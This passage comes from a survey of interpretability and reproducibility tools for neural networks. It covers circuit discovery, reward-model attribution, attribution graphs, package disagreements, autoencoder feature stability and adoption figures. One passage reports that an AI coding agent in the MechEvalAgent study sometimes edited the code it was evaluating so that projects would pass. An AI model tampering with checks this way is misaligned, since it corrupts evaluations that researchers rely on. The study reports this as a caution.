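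All these tools need the model's weights, or a service that has them. NDIF, for example, runs nnsight experiments on models it hosts, so a researcher can patch a large model without owning the hardware. The tools don't work through an ordinary commercial interface that returns only text or token scores. Nadaf points out that no tool of this kind can be used on the reward models inside leading AI companies. Most of the findings below come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they hold for the largest commercial models.

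### Finding circuits with CircuitKIT

CircuitKIT's developers have tested six of its 13 search methods on four families of models, and the other seven, including RelP, only on GPT-2 with the IOI task. Users can supply a spreadsheet of their own examples and write templates that turn each row into a clean prompt and a corrupt one.

Most of the methods subtract activations token by token, so the two prompts must have the same number of tokens. By default, the software drops pairs whose lengths differ, which can change the dataset without the user noticing. For example, if replacing "John" with a rarer name adds a token, the software drops that pair, and the study may end up covering only common names. A report should therefore give the number of dropped pairs.

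To check a circuit, CircuitKIT disables everything outside it and computes

F = (score with the circuit alone − corrupt score) / (clean score − corrupt score).

With a clean score of 3 and a corrupt score of −3, a circuit that scores 2.4 gets F = 5.4/6 = 0.9. F depends on how the software disables the components outside the circuit. The patching check sets their values to those from the corrupt run, while the ablation check sets them to zeros or averages. Seth and colleagues compared the six better-tested methods on IOI with GPT-2 Small, using zeros for ablation.

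| Method | How it searches | Patching score | Ablation score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient at one point | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 seconds |
| EAP-IG | Average gradient along a straight path | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 seconds |
| EAP-GP | Average gradient along a path adapted to the model | 1.00 | 0.22 | 140 seconds |
| ACDC | Removes connections one at a time | 0.21 | 0.04 | 55 minutes |
| IBCircuit | Learns which components to keep | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 seconds |
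| CD-T | Splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 seconds |

The first three methods all have a perfect patching score, but their ablation scores range from 0.22 to 0.88. Setting values to zero can put a model in a state that it never reaches with real text, so a low ablation score doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong. The developers acknowledge that ACDC's poor results come partly from forcing its circuit into a fixed size. CD-T did well on both checks, but its top components included none of the attention heads that earlier research had linked to IOI. These results cover only one small model and one task, so they don't support a general ranking of the methods.

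The other checks test whether the circuit stays the same on new samples of prompts, holds up when prompts are reworded, outperforms random circuits of equal size, and works on a related task. These checks are a good reason to use the package. But CircuitKIT produces one set of scores for a whole task, so an analyst who suspects that the model uses several strategies has to separate the prompts first.

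### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which makes choosing a target easy. Its data also naturally come in pairs of a preferred answer and a worse one. The reward is r = w·h + b, where h is the final state of the residual stream, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Since every component adds its output to the stream, reward-lens can split the reward exactly into one contribution per component.

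Nadaf applied this to two open reward models, with about 695 pairs of answers for each. In one of them, Skywork, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors for 199 of 200 pairs about helpfulness. On one of these pairs, the last block contributed 5.60 units of reward, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP block changed the reward by 30.31 units, although its contribution was unremarkable. Across six such comparisons, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect ranged from −0.45 to +0.13.

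Nadaf concludes that linear attribution does not predict causal importance. The evidence is weak, because each comparison used a single pair of answers. The attribution also counts only what a component adds directly to the final state. It misses the indirect effect an early block has through 31 later layers, which LRP and attribution patching do count. The result is a good reason not to treat direct contributions as causes, but it is not evidence against attribution in general. The first block's large effects are also unsurprising, because patching it replaces basic information about the words in the answer.

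On the hardware Nadaf used, attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair, and patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair. For 695 pairs, attribution takes about two hours and patching about two weeks. A practical compromise is to compute attributions for every pair, cluster them, and patch a few pairs from each cluster.

### Averages that hide strategies

Suppose an analyst patches one attention head on 100 prompts and finds an effect of +2 on 50 of them and −2 on the other 50. The mean effect is 0, so a ranking by mean would put this head below one with an effect of 0.1 on every prompt, even though the first head strongly influences all 100 answers. A histogram of the effects shows both their size and the split into two groups, whereas the mean absolute effect, 2, shows only their size.

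When a study covers many components, each prompt has a list of effects, one per component, and the analyst can cluster these lists the same way as heatmaps. For example, if one head has an effect of 2 on one group of prompts and −2 on another, and a second head has the opposite pattern, the groups' lists are (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which are 5.66 apart. The analyst can then look for what the prompts in each group have in common. A report should include the mean and spread of each important effect and the share of prompts in each cluster.

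In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this kind. Their method, ACC++, traces the signals that cause each attention head to read from a particular token. It needs only one run per prompt and no corrupted version of the prompt. They traced a circuit for every IOI prompt that the model answered correctly, measured the overlap between circuits, and clustered them.

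GPT-2's circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the right answer was the first or the second name in the prompt. One attention head in layer 9 helped produce the answer in both clusters but received different signals in each, which a list of the important heads alone would not show. The head relied on a signal that marked the second item in a pair when the answer came second, and on signals about sentence structure more broadly when it came first.

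Clusters of circuits could reflect only similar wording in the prompts, just as clusters of heatmaps can reflect similar photographs. A comparison with Pythia-160M, another small model, provides some evidence against that in this case. Pythia-160M formed smaller clusters that followed the wording of the prompts instead of the order of the names. If the clusters came only from the text, the two models should have produced similar ones.

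The descriptions of the signals are less certain. A language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals and 31% of Gemma-2 2B's had a description that worked reliably better on relevant texts than on random ones.

### Clustering before looking for a circuit

Most circuit-finding software scores every connection on every prompt, averages the scores and keeps the highest-ranking connections. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this method by mixing two tasks. Half the prompts were sums such as "10 + 50 =", and half asked which object was in a particular box.

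| Circuit found on (Llama-3.1-8B) | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task doesn't work on the other task. The circuit from the mixture does well on both because it contains parts of both circuits, so a high faithfulness score isn't evidence that the model uses a single strategy.

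Variation within one task can have the same effect. Rai and colleagues made several versions of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. Each version's circuit worked on the other version in only 43 pairs. Only one of the two circuits did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

The software clusters the prompts first and then finds a circuit for each cluster. For each prompt, it keeps the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the attribution. It reduces each set to 20 numbers and uses k-means to group the prompts. The method largely separated the versions in all 7 pairs where neither version's circuit worked on the other. In 4 of those 7, the new circuits also clearly worked on different versions, compared with 2 when the prompts were split at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently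 better than random splits.

The method can find large differences but is unreliable for small ones. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the known number of versions, because the automatic choice produced too many. An analyst with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know that number. The method also discards the signs of the important connections, because it keeps only the set of them. If the head with effects of +2 and −2 were the only difference between two groups of prompts, the method could not separate them.

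Components that recur across prompts may not form a strategy for the task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks. With EAP-IG, the heads and MLP blocks that recurred in at least half of the prompts made up about 89% of a typical prompt's circuit. But removing them reduced performance on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. The model probably needs many of these components to process almost any text.

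Individual neurons showed the opposite pattern. Removing a task's neurons hurt that task much more than removing another task's neurons did, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. An analyst should compare a shared set of components with the components for unrelated prompts before calling the set a strategy.

### Attribution graphs for many prompts

An attribution graph shows in more detail how a model processes one prompt. Its points represent input tokens, internal features or neurons, and possible outputs, and its lines show how much one point influenced another. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to produce "Austin".

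A graph can contain hundreds of features, so researchers group similar ones by hand, which can take one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group the features instead. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the middle step, such as Texas. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, which is good evidence that the model being studied uses them. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to describe the steps that earlier research had found.

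The researchers also annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts. This costs roughly $50, at about 5 cents per small graph. Doing it by hand would take at least 1,000 hours. Another language model chose ten graphs for review, and the researchers considered two of them interesting. In one, the model being studied continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the prompt never mentions water. Patel and colleagues interpret this as planning ahead, because the model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". But "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river, so a simple association could also explain it. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs by hand, so the screening may have missed some interesting ones.

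This kind of screening finds unusual graphs, not patterns that recur. Several projects from 2026 combine graphs across prompts, in different ways. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does so for different phrasings of the same fact. It adds up each feature's scores over all tokens in a prompt, scales them, and combines the totals Φ from m prompts with a power mean:

(1/m · Σ Φ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose feature A scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while feature B scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary mean of 1. Setting ρ = ½ favours features that recur, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.25. Setting ρ = 2 favours features with a strong effect on a single phrasing, so A gets 1 and B gets 2. An analyst learns more from seeing both values than from the mean.

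*Circuit-Diff* also discards features whose direction changes between prompts. That makes sense if every phrasing should trigger the same mechanism, but it would discard components relevant to a search for different strategies, such as the one that was +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half.

*ADAG* clusters features instead of prompts. For each prompt, it records which input tokens a neuron depends on and which outputs it supports, then compares neurons on both. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, so neurons with a similarity of 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs get 0.18, while an ordinary mean would give 0.5. It then averages the combined similarities over the prompts where both neurons appear and applies spectral clustering, the technique behind SpRAy. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues recovered the model's steps for naming state capitals and found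 groups of neurons they could adjust to influence harmful medical advice.

Averaging can again hide differences between prompts. Two neurons with a similarity of 0.9 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half average 0.45, the same as two neurons that are moderately similar throughout. Running the clustering separately on different groups of prompts is a useful way to check whether the groups of neurons change.

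*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead counts how often features recur across graphs, using 100 prompts for each concept, such as toxicity or sentiment. The graphs differed somewhat from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random features. Such counts are easy to report and good at revealing features that many prompts share. They are less suited to finding a rare strategy, because its features may appear in only a few graphs. To find one, the analyst has to cluster the prompts by the features in their graphs and inspect the small clusters.

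### Searching what models write

Other tools work with text alone. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, uses language models to search and cluster large collections of transcripts, for example to find every conversation in which an AI agent gave up on a task. Such tools don't need a model's weights, so they also work for commercial models. They can show how often a behaviour occurs and which prompts tend to precede it, and an analyst can then edit those prompts to test which words trigger it. But text cannot show which internal components caused an answer. In the IOI study by Franco and colleagues, GPT-2 gave the right name for both name orders, so an analyst could not tell from its answers that it had used two kinds of circuit. An analyst can ask the model to explain itself, but would still have to intervene on its internal components to check the explanation.

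## Reproducing results across runs and software packages

Suppose an audit finds that 12% of a network's "horse" predictions rely on a copyright notice. Rerunning the audit's code on the same network and photographs should give 12% again. Computing the same attributions with another package should also give about 12%, because the network hasn't changed. Retraining the network or using other photographs may give a different figure even if nobody made a mistake. For example, the new network may rely on the notice less. People often use the word "reproducible" for all three cases, but evidence that a result is reproducible in one case is only weak evidence that it is in the others.

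### Rerunning the same analysis

The same code rarely gives exactly the same numbers on different hardware. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, ran a trained image classifier on a photograph of a spaniel and a kitten, once on a CPU and once on a GPU. The probability of "cocker spaniel" was 0.567626 on the CPU and 0.567619 on the GPU. The 17 most probable classes were in the same order on both.

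Small differences like these usually come from rounding. A computer rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Graphics processors split up long sums differently from ordinary processors.

A difference of 0.000007 is invisible in a heatmap, but it can affect later steps that apply a cut-off. If a heatmap's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, rounding can swap them and change an edge in the graph used for spectral clustering. It is therefore best to compare attributions within a stated tolerance, such as 0.001, and clusters by the share of members they have in common.

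Random steps, such as the noise in SmoothGrad and the starting positions in k-means and t-SNE, cause larger differences. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes a rerun repeat the same random choices, but it doesn't show whether other seeds would give a similar result.

Training is harder to repeat than attribution. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich list obstacles that include operating systems, numerical libraries, graphics drivers and settings that libraries such as Keras apply without the user's knowledge. Publishing the trained weights avoids most of these problems for an attribution study, because nobody has to retrain the network.

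Publishing full tables also helps, because readers can use them to catch errors in the text. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich write that cutting the animals' paws out of the photograph raised the probability of "Persian cat" from 0.5% to 30%, but their table gives 0.030, which is 3%.

### Integrated gradients in two packages

In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) compared the results of running the same method in different packages. They did this for five methods, which were saliency, occlusion, feature ablation, deconvolution and integrated gradients. They trained a convolutional network to recognise right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, from 12-channel electrocardiograms. The data were 3,316 recordings from the public PTB-XL collection, with equal numbers of healthy and affected cases. The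 network classified 96.98% of the test recordings correctly.

The researchers computed integrated gradients with TSInterpret, which calls Captum, and with SIGN-XAI-2, which builds on Zennit. They ran both on the same network with the same settings, a baseline of zeros and 50 steps along the path, and compared the two sets of attributions for 443 test recordings.

| Comparison of the two versions | Result |
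|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation | −0.14 |
| Median rank correlation | −0.17 |
| Standard deviation of the rank correlation | 0.11 |
| Recordings with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 of 443 |
| Mean overlap of the top 5% of points | 0.26 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both versions ranked the points in the same order of importance, and 0 would mean no relationship between the rankings. The negative average means that points that ranked highly in one version tended to rank slightly lower in the other.

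The overlap is the number of points in both top groups divided by the number in at least one. A value of 0.26 means that the groups had about 41% of their points in common, whereas two random selections would share about 5%. The two versions' results matched much better than chance for the strongest evidence, even though they differed across the recording as a whole. Someone who looked only at the brightest points would see partial agreement, but a clustering algorithm that used every value would receive very different data from the two packages.

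In one example recording, only the Zennit-based version highlighted the M-shaped wave that doctors look for in this condition. This does not show that Zennit was right, because a network can reach 97% accuracy using another part of the signal.

Peter and colleagues give no cause for the disagreement, but a simple check could narrow it down. In integrated gradients, the attributions should add up to the score for the input minus the score for the baseline. If a recording scores 8 and the baseline, a flat line of zeros, scores 1, the total should be close to 7. A version with a very different total is not computing integrated gradients correctly for that score. If both totals are right, the next step is to run both packages on a network small enough to work out by hand.

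The other four methods gave identical explanations when the settings matched. The researchers also compared the one evaluation metric that the packages Quantus and time_interpret shared, the area under the ROC curve. It measures how well an attribution separates relevant points from irrelevant ones, and the two packages gave consistent values.

The 443 recordings leave little doubt that the versions disagree systematically on this network, but one network can't show how common such disagreements are. Peter and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work by Le and colleagues in which metrics varied substantially between implementations. The size of the test set is also unclear, since it was supposedly 10% of the 3,316 recordings, which would be about 332, not 443.

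### How one unreported option can reverse a ranking

Packages can also give different results because their users chose different options without reporting them. For example, a model with the score f = 3x + y gives 13 for the input x = 1, y = 10.

| Option | Attribution of x | Attribution of y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | x |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 10 | y |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 10 | y |
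| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 9) | 3 | 1 | x |

All four rows are correct. The gradient gives the effect of a one-unit increase, while the other methods measure how much of the score a feature accounts for compared with a baseline (always zero for gradient times input). Moving the baseline for y from 0 to 9 reverses the ranking.

Preprocessing can have a similar effect. If y is a length in centimetres and someone converts it to millimetres, its value rises from 10 to 100, and its weight must fall from 1 to 0.1 to keep the model's predictions the same. The gradient for y also falls from 1 to 0.1, but the gradient times the input is still 10.

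If a paper reports only "gradient-based attributions", readers can't tell which feature would rank first. Peter and colleagues matched the baseline and the number of steps, so neither can explain their result.

### Two studies rebuilt in Murano

Another way to test published results is to rebuild the whole experiment in different software. In August 2026, Makou and colleagues did this for two studies of language models using Murano, their framework for connecting interpretability libraries. In Murano, an experiment is a list of steps, such as loading prompts, recording activations and intervening on a component. Each step specifies the results it needs and produces. Most steps also use a common address system, in which "L5.self_attn.h3" is attention head 3 in layer 5. This makes it harder to patch the wrong head after moving results from one library to another.

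The first experiment came from a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues of indirect object identification, the task in which GPT-2 has to continue a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". They identified "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The second came from a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark, who subtracted the average activations for false statements from those for true ones to get a "truth direction". Adding this direction to Llama 2 13B's activations should make the model treat a false statement as true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the intervention closes the whole gap between the model's responses to false and true statements.

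| Finding | Original | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Heads L9H9, L9H6, L10H0 | The same three had the strongest effects |
| Heads that lower the right name's score | L10H7, L11H10 | The same two had the strongest effects |
| Tested names among a name mover's top five tokens | 100% | 96–100% |
| S-inhibition heads affect what name movers look for | Yes | In two of the three name movers |
| Adding the truth direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
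| Subtracting it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The S-inhibition result is the clearest mismatch. Patching the signal from the S-inhibition heads through two of the name movers weakened the model's preference for the right name by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupt prompts. Patching it through the remaining name mover, L9H6, strengthened the preference by 4.9%.

Makou and colleagues also replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages. The model's preference for the right name should have dropped if it needed these heads, but it rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Other heads may have taken over. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out that language models can have backup circuits that become active only when the main circuit fails. The reproduction doesn't test this explanation.

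In the truth-direction study, the two intervention effects matched well, but other results were further apart. Makou and colleagues also compared 24 accuracy figures for classifiers that separate true from false statements, and the largest difference was 10.53 percentage points.

These reproductions are good evidence that someone can recover the main findings with new software. They provide little evidence about whether the findings hold more widely, because the models were the same and Makou and colleagues did not vary the prompts or settings systematically. Without that variation, it is also hard to tell whether 0.88 and 0.85 differ by more than chance.

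### Running the code behind a paper

Rebuilding a study takes a lot of work, so *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a program meant to automate part of the checking. It uses the AI coding agent Claude Code to read an interpretability project, run its code and fill in a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

The questions cover coherence, reproducibility and generalisability. For coherence, the agent checks whether the conclusions match the results and whether the authors report uncertainty. For reproducibility, it runs the code, then repeats the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the original report. A separate agent compares the results, allowing a deviation of 5%. For generalisability, an agent tries the finding on a new model or new data. This part is a weak test because a single successful example is enough to pass.

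Bai and colleagues applied the program to 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten answering open questions. The other ten were repositories published by human researchers. The program evaluated each project three times, and a failure in any run counted as a failure.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Some of the failures were serious:

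- An AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the repeat gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples without the report mentioning it.
- Another AI-written report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance.
- One human-written repository lacked the code for two experiments in the paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

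The figure of 90% sounds worse than it is, partly because the reproducibility checklist has ten or eleven items, depending on whether the project includes a demonstration. The average failure rate per item is close to 22%. If each item failed independently at that rate, 92% of projects would fail at least one of ten items. One item covers code that unnecessarily repeats an earlier computation, which is untidy but doesn't make a result irreproducible. Human experts agreed with the program on that item in only 30% to 40% of cases.

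The program and the experts agreed on more than 80% of the answers. The experts found 87 failures. The program caught 67 of these and reported another 51 that the experts had missed. When Bai and colleagues didn't let the program see or run the code, agreement fell to about 45%, which is the study's best evidence that reading a paper is no substitute for running its code.

There are reasons to be cautious about the program. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project was examined by only one of them. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the code it was supposed to evaluate so that the project would pass. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files, but anyone using a similar tool should check afterwards that the original files haven't changed.

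The program is most useful for finding problems that would take a person hours to find. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the program usually needed less than 30 minutes for AI-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones. A project that passes may still be wrong, since code can run without errors and compute the wrong thing.

### New prompts, new circuits

Code that gives identical results on every rerun may still find a different circuit when the set of prompts changes slightly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. They made 100 new datasets from each original one by picking prompts at random with replacement (bootstrapping), and used each one to search for a circuit. Each new dataset is the same size as the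 original but lacks about 37% of its prompts.

Pairs of these circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, or about 14 shared connections if each circuit has 20. Circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped more, at 0.799.

Part of the variation comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly by patching, the effect of a typical connection still varied between prompts by about half its average. Attribution patching added noise, and the variation then often exceeded the average. The settings also had a large influence. On one task, Llama circuits from seven combinations of settings had overlaps as low as 0.086 with the group's most central circuit.

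*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, a method that reduces the noise by changing how the software averages gradients. EAP-IG, the popular form of attribution patching, gives equal weight to every step on the path between the corrupt and clean prompts. CEAP instead weights each step by how much the component's activation changes during it.

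Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 4, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 2, by the total change, 1, and gets 2. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by that step's change and gets 4 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 3.6, the actual change in the score. Wu and colleagues compared circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts and found that CEAP's were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more so.

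A better average doesn't help if the model uses different circuits for different wordings. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular and plural nouns. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups.

This result and the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts can both be true, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task, and they compared circuits for whole datasets instead of single prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can test every wording. A more modest solution is to state which wordings a circuit covers, and to cluster the prompts first if they use several wordings.

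They also explain that a good circuit can score very poorly on individual prompts because the faithfulness score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect. If those effects are 1.04 and 1, the ratio is 1.04, close to the ideal value of 1. If they are 0.05 and 0.01, the circuit is off by the same 0.04, but the ratio is 5. Reporting both effects along with their ratio keeps a few prompts with tiny effects from dominating the result.

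Some procedures are much more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a test on 100 ImageNet classes in which 40 runs of the search with different random seeds produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.973. However, the seeds affected only the search, which averages over 1,000 random deletions in each run. The image network stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that a retrained network would have the same circuits.

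### Retraining the model

Bali and colleagues tested the effect of retraining by training small language models of 26 designs from scratch, with 50 random seeds for each design of two to eight layers and five for each 12-layer design. For each attention head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other model with that design. They measured similarity by comparing which tokens the heads read from in a fixed set of prompts.

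In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to influence the output more than other heads in their layer, so an analyst can't dismiss them. Longer prompts lowered the similarity. Training with AdamW, an algorithm that keeps the weights from growing too large, raised it considerably.

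A similarity of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads are the same. The method picks the best match among several candidates, which raises the figure, and two heads can read from similar tokens but do different things with them. The study also covers only heads, not whole circuits.

A head may still have a counterpart somewhere else in the retrained model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that read from the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps in Pythia models trained with different seeds, but their positions varied. A claim about "head 3 in layer 5" may therefore hold for only one version, even if every version develops a head that reads from the previous token. Reports should describe what a component does as well as where it is.

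Retraining is practical for smaller networks, including many image classifiers. If an analyst trains five networks and all of them rely on the copyright notice, this reliance is probably common among networks trained the same way. But with only five networks, the 95% confidence interval for the share that rely on it extends down to about 48%.

### Retraining the autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation, because two of them trained on the same language model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that rebuild the activations from it. Two autoencoders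 with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. With about 33,000 features on the smaller Pythia 160M, the share was 42%. Even when they compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, they found about 35% of the features in only one.

Features without a counterpart in another autoencoder can still be easy to interpret. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. A convincing description is therefore not evidence that the feature will appear in other autoencoders.

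Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed individual features over many more runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature came back. The average was about 75%, but most features came back either almost every time or almost never. The 75% average is not directly comparable with the 30% and 42% because they studied a different model, used smaller autoencoders and compared only the weights that rebuild the activations.

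They then removed features and measured the effect. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature they removed. Removing the stable features still degraded the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to represent superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

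Unstable features mostly lie in a part of the activation space that stays the same from run to run, so they are not just noise, but each autoencoder divides that part up differently. Suppose one autoencoder learns three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between features from different sets is 0.67, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

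An analyst who groups prompts by autoencoder features should therefore repeat the grouping with a second autoencoder. If the same prompts are grouped together again, the group doesn't depend on how one autoencoder happened to divide the space. Discarding the unstable features first is risky in a search for rare strategies, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured only average effects over a large amount of text.

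### What automated tests guarantee

Programming errors don't cause most of this variation, but they can produce equally misleading results. A unit test runs one small part of a program on an input with a known answer. For the epsilon rule with a very small ε, for example, a test could check that contributions of 3 and −2 receive relevance of about 3 and −2. Continuous integration usually runs such tests with several versions of Python and the backend. If the tests pass, the program still gives the expected answers for those inputs in those environments.

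Software that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs. The reported fault in one of Captum's LRP rules affects only negative inputs, so a test with positive inputs would not reveal it. Tests that call a function only once can also miss faults. Before version 0.9.0, Captum deleted the user's rules after each call, and a test would detect this only if it made two calls in a row and compared the results.

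A test's expected answer can be wrong, or correct for a different question. For f = 3x + y, one package might test for attributions of 3 and 1 and another for 3 and 10. Both would pass their own tests but rank the features in opposite orders. A better way to find such differences would be for the developers of every package to test it on a shared set of small models with agreed answers.

Some tests check very little. One failure that Bai and colleagues found was validation code that checked only whether an item was on a list, not whether it was valid for the task. Murano checks that each step receives the type of data it expects, but doesn't check the type of data the step produces. Data of the right type can still contain the wrong values, for example if someone has attached the labels to the wrong images.

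Tests also need a sensible tolerance. A test that required eight identical digits would fail when the spaniel's probability was computed on a different processor. A tolerance of 0.1 would let many real errors pass. A tolerance of 0.001 would accept the rounding difference and catch most errors large enough to affect a ranking.

Users can add tests that don't require knowing the right attribution in advance. They can check that integrated gradients attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline, that an image gets the same attribution in a batch of 1 and a batch of 100, and that shuffling the images doesn't change any image's result. These tests take minutes and cover the user's own model, which the package's developers have probably never seen. They can't show that a cluster is a real strategy or that a retrained network would use it.

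### What a paper should record

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much circuits change over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Small circuits can fall below that threshold because of a single connection. For example, two circuits that share six of their seven connections have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75. Reporting the overlap, the size of the circuits and the connections that appear in nearly every sample is more informative than reporting only whether the circuits meet the threshold. Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the corrupt prompts and disclosing when a result appears only with certain settings.

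A paper that uses dataset-wide analysis should record:

- the exact model, with its weights or a checksum of the weights file, its preprocessing and, if known, its training seed
- the identifiers of all samples or prompts, the rules for selecting them, and the number excluded at each step
- the versions of every package, including packages that another package calls, as well as Python, the backend, the drivers and the hardware
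- the score that the attributions explain, such as a logit, a probability or a difference between two logits
- the attribution formula and all its options, including the baseline, number of steps, LRP rules, treatment of signs, and any multiplication by the input
- the pooling, normalisation, distance and clustering settings, with the full range of values tried and the random seeds
- for circuits, the corrupt prompts, the method of averaging and selecting connections, and the overlap between circuits from resampled and reworded prompts
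- for sparse autoencoders, the size, training data and seed, and how often the important features reappear in other runs
- the number of samples in each group, the effect of each intervention and its control, and confidence intervals for both
- the number of networks trained, and how many of them showed the reported strategy
- the raw attributions for a few public inputs, with their totals, so that users of other packages can compare their own
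- one command that reruns the analysis from the stored data, with the expected results and an acceptable tolerance

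## How research has adopted these tools

Researchers use attribution packages far more than packages for grouping and inspecting attributions. Public usage figures clearly support this, although none measures how many studies examined explanations for a whole dataset.

### What the usual figures measure

Most of these projects keep their code on GitHub, where users can star a project to mark it as a favourite. Stars measure awareness more than use, and they accumulate because few people remove them. In September 2025, iNNvestigate had 1,302 stars according to Ecosyste.ms, a public catalogue of open-source software. Zennit had about a sixth as many that spring, but iNNvestigate is older and has had longer to collect them.

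Stars are also a poor guide to quality. Peter and colleagues scored six packages from 0 to 5 on maintenance, interaction with users and documentation. Only SIGN-XAI-2 got full marks on all three, and it had six stars.

Download counts measure how often computers fetch a package, not how many people use it. According to PyPI Stats, a website that tracks downloads from the Python package index PyPI, some organisations keep a mirror, or complete copy, of the index. Mirrors fetch every new release automatically, which makes little difference to a popular package's count. In an example from the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, the testing tool pytest had 26,190,085 downloads in 30 days, of which 24,334,215 came through the standard installer, pip. Mirrors and all other installers made up the remaining 7%. The effect could be larger for CoRelAy, which had 379 downloads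 in a month of 2025, shortly after the release of version 1.0.0. If mirrors added 120 downloads to every new release (an invented number), they would account for almost a third of that total.

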